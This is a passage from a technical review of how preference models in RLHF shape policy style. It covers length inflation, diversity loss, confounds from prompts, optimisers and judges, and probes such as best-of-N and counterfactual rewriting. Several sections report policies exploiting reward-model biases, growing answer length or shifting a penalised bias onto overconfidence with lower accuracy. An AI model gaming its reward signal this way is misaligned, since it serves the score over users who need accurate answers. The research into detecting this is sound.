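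With a 2-billion-parameter model, the single score identified the more user-friendly answer 50.6 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. The best of the 100 leading directions did so 79.8 percent of the time. For humour, the figures were 69.0 and 96.4 percent. Luo and colleagues chose the best direction for each quality using the test results, which explains part of these gains. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because the best of 100 random guessers would be expected to score only about 64 percent on a test of about 80 examples.

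Luo and colleagues' controlled comparison of scalar models with different scoring layers suggests that a single score can hide less common preferences. They measured how accurately the models predicted preferences but did not test whether a policy trained with several scores writes in more varied styles.

### Measured diversity after training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared the diversity of model outputs before and after RLHF. RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. On some measures it also reduced variety across prompts, which suggests that the policies tended toward one style regardless of the prompt. The study compared stages and methods of training, so it doesn't show whether another form of preference model would have preserved more variety.

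Later work offers two explanations that also don't depend on the preference model's functional form. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) argues that the usual objective often has a best policy with little diversity, so even perfect optimisation would not help. For example, if two styles have equal scores, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a style that the reference policy rarely used stays rare.

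*Verbalized Sampling*, also from 2025, attributes part of the loss to typicality bias, a tendency of annotators to prefer text that seems familiar. Suppose the preference model adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to an answer's score, so that answers the reference policy finds likely score higher. The trained policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

among answers of equal quality. Take two equally good answers, one of which the reference policy writes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and beta at 0.1, the more familiar answer's share rises to 77 percent. A general preference model trained on the same choices would probably learn the bias too, because it is in the data.

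The greater diversity that *RSPO* reports came from changing the regulariser, and Xiao and colleagues also changed the regulariser. Neither study shows how diversity would change if a general preference model replaced a scalar one while the regulariser stayed the same. The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained against Bradley-Terry models and GPM would suit such a test.

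## Telling an effect of form from data, optimiser and judge

A researcher can attribute a change in style to the form of the preference model only after ruling out everything else that differed between the two training runs. The training prompts, the optimiser and the preference data can each change a policy considerably, and the choice of judge affects how large the difference looks.

### The rival causes

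The prompts used to train a policy need not come from the preference data, so they are a separate cause of its style. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on sets of 5,000 prompts from different sources, using the same scalar preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2, throughout. The median AlpacaEval answer had 400 tokens after training on competition mathematics, 528 after questions from many academic subjects, 665 after a mixture of mathematics and chat, and 729 after chat alone. The untrained model's median was 668. With the same preference model, the median answer after training therefore ranged from 40 percent shorter to 9 percent longer than before, depending on the prompts.

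Length and layout explain only part of the chat-trained policies' higher win rates. Style control lowered the Arena-Hard win rates of the runs that included chat prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points, but the order of the policies stayed the same.

The optimiser can matter as much. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, kept the preference model and prompts fixed and changed how GRPO used the scores. Standard GRPO doubled the mean length of Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A rescaled reward kept the mean at 1,178 and gave a slightly higher benchmark score (92.8 against 90.6). The rescaled reward for answer $i$ is

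$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $r_i$ is the original reward, between 0 and 1, $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, an answer of average length with a reward of 0.8 ends up with 0.60. An answer twice as long would need an original reward of 1.0, the maximum, to match it.

Li and colleagues used the same preference model as Yin and colleagues. On AlpacaEval, Li and colleagues' standard GRPO run raised the mean response length from 778 tokens to 1,670, while none of Yin and colleagues' reward-model runs raised the median length by more than 9 percent. The form of the preference model therefore cannot explain this difference.

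Length can grow even in text that the preference model never receives. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a reasoning model against a pairwise generative judge that received only the final answers. Responses quickly became longer, but most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer. A researcher who measured the whole output would wrongly conclude that the judge favoured long answers.

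Preference models of the same form can also differ in data, size and maker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine scalar models by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each preference model scored them to produce its own DPO dataset. For each prompt, the chosen answer was the one the preference model scored highest, and the rejected answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three models without this training.

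The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and four of the nine fell below the starting model's 1178. With a 44-point gap, the best policy would beat the worst about 56 percent of the time. Two preference models from one family, InternLM2, produced policies 31 points apart, so differences within a form can be large. Style control narrowed the range only from 44 points to 39, which suggests that style accounted for little of the spread. The confidence intervals, about 10 points either way, reflect the limited number of votes but not the variation between training runs.

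The choice of judge can change how good a style looks, though not a count of words or bullets. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, Yin and colleagues' chat-trained policy had a length-controlled win rate 31.3 points higher than the policy trained to get mathematics answers right. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap was 13.0 points. The order was the same, but anyone comparing gaps across papers could mistake a change of judge for a change in the policy.

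### A factorial design

The most direct remedy is a factorial design, in which researchers train policies for every combination of the suspected causes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) is a partial precedent that treats the preference data, the training algorithm, the preference model and the policy's training prompts as separate factors and measures performance. A study of style would add the form of the preference model as a factor and count the four traits.

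Suppose researchers cross two forms with two preference datasets and two optimisers. They train all the preference models from one base model and all the policies from one starting point, on the same prompts. The mean answer lengths, in tokens, might look like this:

| Form | Dataset A, DPO | Dataset A, GRPO | Dataset B, DPO | Dataset B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 300 | 380 | 260 | 340 |
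| Pairwise | 310 | 450 | 270 | 410 |

The pairwise model makes answers 10 tokens longer under DPO and 70 tokens longer under GRPO, with either dataset. The average effect of form, 40 tokens, is not close to the effect under either optimiser. Dataset B shortens answers by 40 tokens in every case. If researchers trained only two policies, one with the Bradley-Terry model, dataset A and DPO, and the other with the pairwise model, dataset B and GRPO, they would find a difference of 110 tokens but could not tell how much of it came from the form, the dataset or the optimiser.

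Interactions like this occur in practice. Yin and colleagues also trained policies with a verifier, which checks only whether the final answer is correct. Those policies' median answer length on AlpacaEval was 434 to 440 tokens. Replacing the verifier with the preference model shortened the answers by about 40 tokens when the policy trained on mathematics, but lengthened them by about 90 when it trained on questions from many subjects. Generalising from either prompt set alone would have given the wrong direction of the effect for the other.

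Each combination needs several runs with different random seeds, and the preference models need retraining as well as the policies. Suppose retraining a preference model typically shifts the policy's mean length by 60 tokens, and retraining only the policy shifts it by 40 (both standard deviations). The researchers can afford four policies per form. If all four learn from one preference model, the standard error of the difference between forms is

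$$\sqrt{2\left(60^2 + \tfrac{40^2}{4}\right)} \approx 89 \text{ tokens}$$

If each policy learns from its own preference model, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\,(60^2 + 40^2)}{4}} \approx 51 \text{ tokens}$$

The second design trains the same number of policies but estimates the effect of form much more precisely. Extra policy seeds cannot reveal that one preference model happened to learn an unusual bias toward length.

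Researchers should measure several traits in every run, because pressure on one can change another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the preference model's score. They tried three penalty strengths, including zero, with four seeds each. Between no penalty and the strongest one, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. However, the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so ordinary preference training did not cause these changes.

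### Comparing policies at equal KL

Preference models of different forms can move policies by very different amounts at the same beta, so it is fairer to compare the policies at the same KL divergence.

Researchers already do this for quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces a well-known plot from Gao et al. of reward against KL, with one colour for each size of preference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compares training methods by the win rate each one achieves at a given square root of KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) summarises Gao et al. as finding that the expected gain in true reward is proportional to the square root of KL, which makes the square root a natural scale.

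For style, the vertical axis would show length, list use or another trait. The researcher saves checkpoints during training and has each one answer the same prompts, then uses the answers to measure the trait and estimate the KL. Plotting the trait against the KL gives a curve for each preference model.

Suppose that after 1,000 steps, a policy trained against a scalar model has a KL of 4 from the starting policy and its responses are 60 tokens longer, while a policy trained against a pairwise model has a KL of 9 and its responses are 120 tokens longer. At an earlier checkpoint, the pairwise policy had a KL of 4 and its responses were 70 tokens longer. The policies differ by 60 tokens at equal steps but only 10 at equal KL, so most of the apparent effect of form came from the pairwise policy moving further from the starting policy.

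Policies with equal KL can still differ in style. Dropping one of two equally common styles adds at most 0.69 to the KL, so a policy with a KL of 4 could have changed its layout completely or hardly at all.

Comparing policies at equal KL has two weaknesses. First, the KL of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a policy that writes longer answers tends to accumulate more KL even if each token changes no more than before. Matching on KL can then limit that policy to smaller changes per token. Second, the preference model partly determines how far the policy moves. If one form reliably pushes policies further at the settings developers use, their users will get the longer answers, and a comparison at equal KL will hide this. It makes sense to report the difference both at equal KL and at each form's usual settings.

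### Best-of-N selection as a probe

Researchers can measure a preference model's effect on style without training a policy. They apply best-of-N sampling to the reference policy and compare the style of the selected answers with that of the average answer.

Suppose that among answers to the same prompt, score and length are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and that length has a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$. An answer whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average is then $\rho\,\sigma_L\,z$ tokens longer than average. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the selected answer is longer by

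$$0.4 \times 150 \times 1.77 \approx 106 \text{ tokens}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, it is 53 tokens longer. The standard error of either figure would be about 7 tokens with 500 prompts, so two such preference models could easily be told apart with the probe.

This probe also takes care of the scale problem, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. If no two scores tie, an answer that outranks a share $u$ of the reference policy's answers becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

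$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Selecting from 16 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.84, whichever scalar model does the selecting. Comparing scalar models at the same number of answers, N, therefore compares them at equal KL. Using a larger N puts them under more optimisation pressure. Frick and colleagues note that selecting from 32 answers shifts the distribution about as far as PPO does.

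One pool of answers is enough for every smaller N. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) average over all subsets of size N by counting how many each answer would win. Suppose four answers, from lowest score to highest, have 180, 260, 220 and 340 tokens, an average of 250. Of the six possible pairs, the second answer wins one, the third wins two and the fourth wins three. The mean length for best-of-2 is $(260 + 2 \times 220 + 3 \times 340)/6$, or about 287 tokens. It is 310 for best-of-3 and 340 for best-of-4. They developed the method to estimate quality, but it works for any trait.

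The correlation between score and length has to be measured among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that removes the trend between the two. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four leading preference models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. These models had begun to favour shorter answers, even though the pooled figure made the bias seem to have gone. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids pooling raw values by rescaling both reward and length for each prompt, using the reference policy's answers, before fitting a line.

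The assumption of normality often fails because answer lengths have a long upper tail and a hard limit. On Arena-Hard, the untrained model in Yin and colleagues' study had a median of 613 tokens and a mean of 1,444, and about a quarter of its answers reached the 4,096-token limit. Suppose 90 percent of a policy's answers average 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.4 between length and score. The other 10 percent repeat themselves up to the limit and get the lowest scores. The overall mean is 770 tokens, but the best of 16 averages about 469, so selection appears to shorten answers by 300 tokens. Among the usable answers, however, it favours ones about 70 tokens longer than average. The assumption also fails when the score rises with length and then levels off, as in Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve. It is safer to average the lengths of the selected answers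 directly, report the median too, and count failed answers separately.

A pairwise model has no scores to sort, so it needs either a tournament or an average win rate. A knockout among 16 answers takes only 15 comparisons, but its winner can depend on the draw. If a judge prefers lists to plain prose, plain prose to chatty prose and chatty prose to lists, then in a knockout of three answers, one in each style, whichever answer sits out the first match always wins. The average win rate avoids this but takes 120 comparisons, or 240 with both orders. It also suits both forms, since ranking answers by average win rate under a Bradley-Terry model gives the same order as ranking them by score. (A pairwise judge that cycles or guesses selects less sharply than a scalar model, so its KL may be below 1.84.)

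Best-of-N is a limited forecast of training because it can only choose among answers the reference policy already writes, whereas a trained policy can move to text that almost never appeared in the pool. It also shows only which answers the preference model scores highly, and these may not be the best ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the selected answer's score kept rising with N while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

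### Rewriting answers to change one trait

If the best-of-N picks are longer than average, the preference model may be rewarding length itself or a trait that tends to accompany it. Length can be correlated with other traits in unexpected ways. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. On these replies, a preference model that rewarded flattery and ignored length would seem to prefer short answers.

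Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, separate such traits by having a language model rewrite each answer to change only one of them. The rewriting model changes other things too, so they compare two rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. For a long answer, the first rewrite $y'$ makes it short, and the second, $y''$, makes the short version long again. The estimated effect of length is the average of

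$$r(x, y'') - r(x, y')$$

For a short answer, the order reverses. The first rewrite is long and the second is short, so the effect is the first score minus the second. Because the calculation compares two rewrites and leaves out the original answer's score, the rewriting model's habits should cancel out.

Reber and colleagues showed why this matters with a test on film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the first letter affected a scalar model's score. The effect should be close to zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors, though it was not told to, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing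 the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero.

The estimate is unbiased if the rewriting model's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their influence on the score simply adds to that of the trait. The first condition is doubtful for length, because the model may add examples or headings when it lengthens an answer and drop caveats when it shortens one. A researcher can check for this by counting the other traits in both rewrites.

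For several leading preference models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. It also suggested that OffsetBias, a preference model trained to reduce several biases, had reduced length bias less than the plain comparison implied. Some of the length bias reported for preference models may therefore be due to other features of long answers.

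Reber and colleagues note that the method extends to models that compare two answers. The researcher gives the pairwise model both rewrites, in both orders, and averages the log-odds. A Bradley-Terry model's score difference is already in log-odds, so the results from the two forms can be compared directly. Unlike the formatting tests described earlier, this method measures the size of the preference.

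Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how closely such an estimate predicts the style of a trained policy. That style also depends on how common the trait already is in the reference policy's answers, which RATE does not account for.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point for methods that remove a bias from a preference model. They construct four reference policies for which every test on a fixed set of answers gives identical results. Training succeeds with one policy, but with the others it shifts the bias to another trait or makes the answers worse. They recommend testing with at least two reference policies from different model families, under best-of-N selection or actual training. The same precaution would suit a comparison of functional forms. Rewriting answers can identify which trait a preference model rewards, and best-of-N can show how that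 reward affects selection among a particular policy's answers, but only training shows what style the policy learns.

### What each comparison controlled

The main experiments on preference models and style differ widely in their controls. The "Changed" column includes differences that the researchers did not intend to test.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed | Trained a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
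| Zhang and colleagues, GPM and Bradley-Terry | comparisons, base model, starting policy, objective | form, vector rescaling, score scale | yes |
| *Writing-Zero* | starting policy | form, preference data, judge's instructions, optimiser | yes |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, PPO runs | starting policy, optimiser | labels, loss, preference model's base, rounds of training | yes |
| Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD and RLHF | summarisation task | form, objective | yes |
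| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | pairwise form, base model, prompts, optimiser | reward for the judge's critiques | yes |
| Song and colleagues, scoring and comparing judges | base model, comparisons | number of answers read, training reward | no |
| Dong and colleagues, scalar and pairwise models | base model, most of the data | form, output layer, training settings | no |
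| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | judge, answers | instruction to score or compare | no |
| Zhao and colleagues, fitted curve | comparisons, base model, answer pairs, DPO settings | loss | yes |
| Bu and colleagues, ALBM | comparisons, base model, PPO settings | structure of the score, loss | yes |
| Singhal and colleagues, balanced data | scalar form, optimiser | comparisons | yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | preference model | penalty | yes |
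| Yin and colleagues, reward-model runs | preference model, optimiser, number of prompts | source of prompts | yes |
| Li and colleagues, rescaled reward | preference model, prompts, starting policy | use of the scores | yes |
| Frick and colleagues | starting policy, prompts, sampled answers, DPO | preference model's data, size and maker | yes |
| Lamparth and colleagues, length penalty | preference model, prompts, optimiser | penalty per token | yes |
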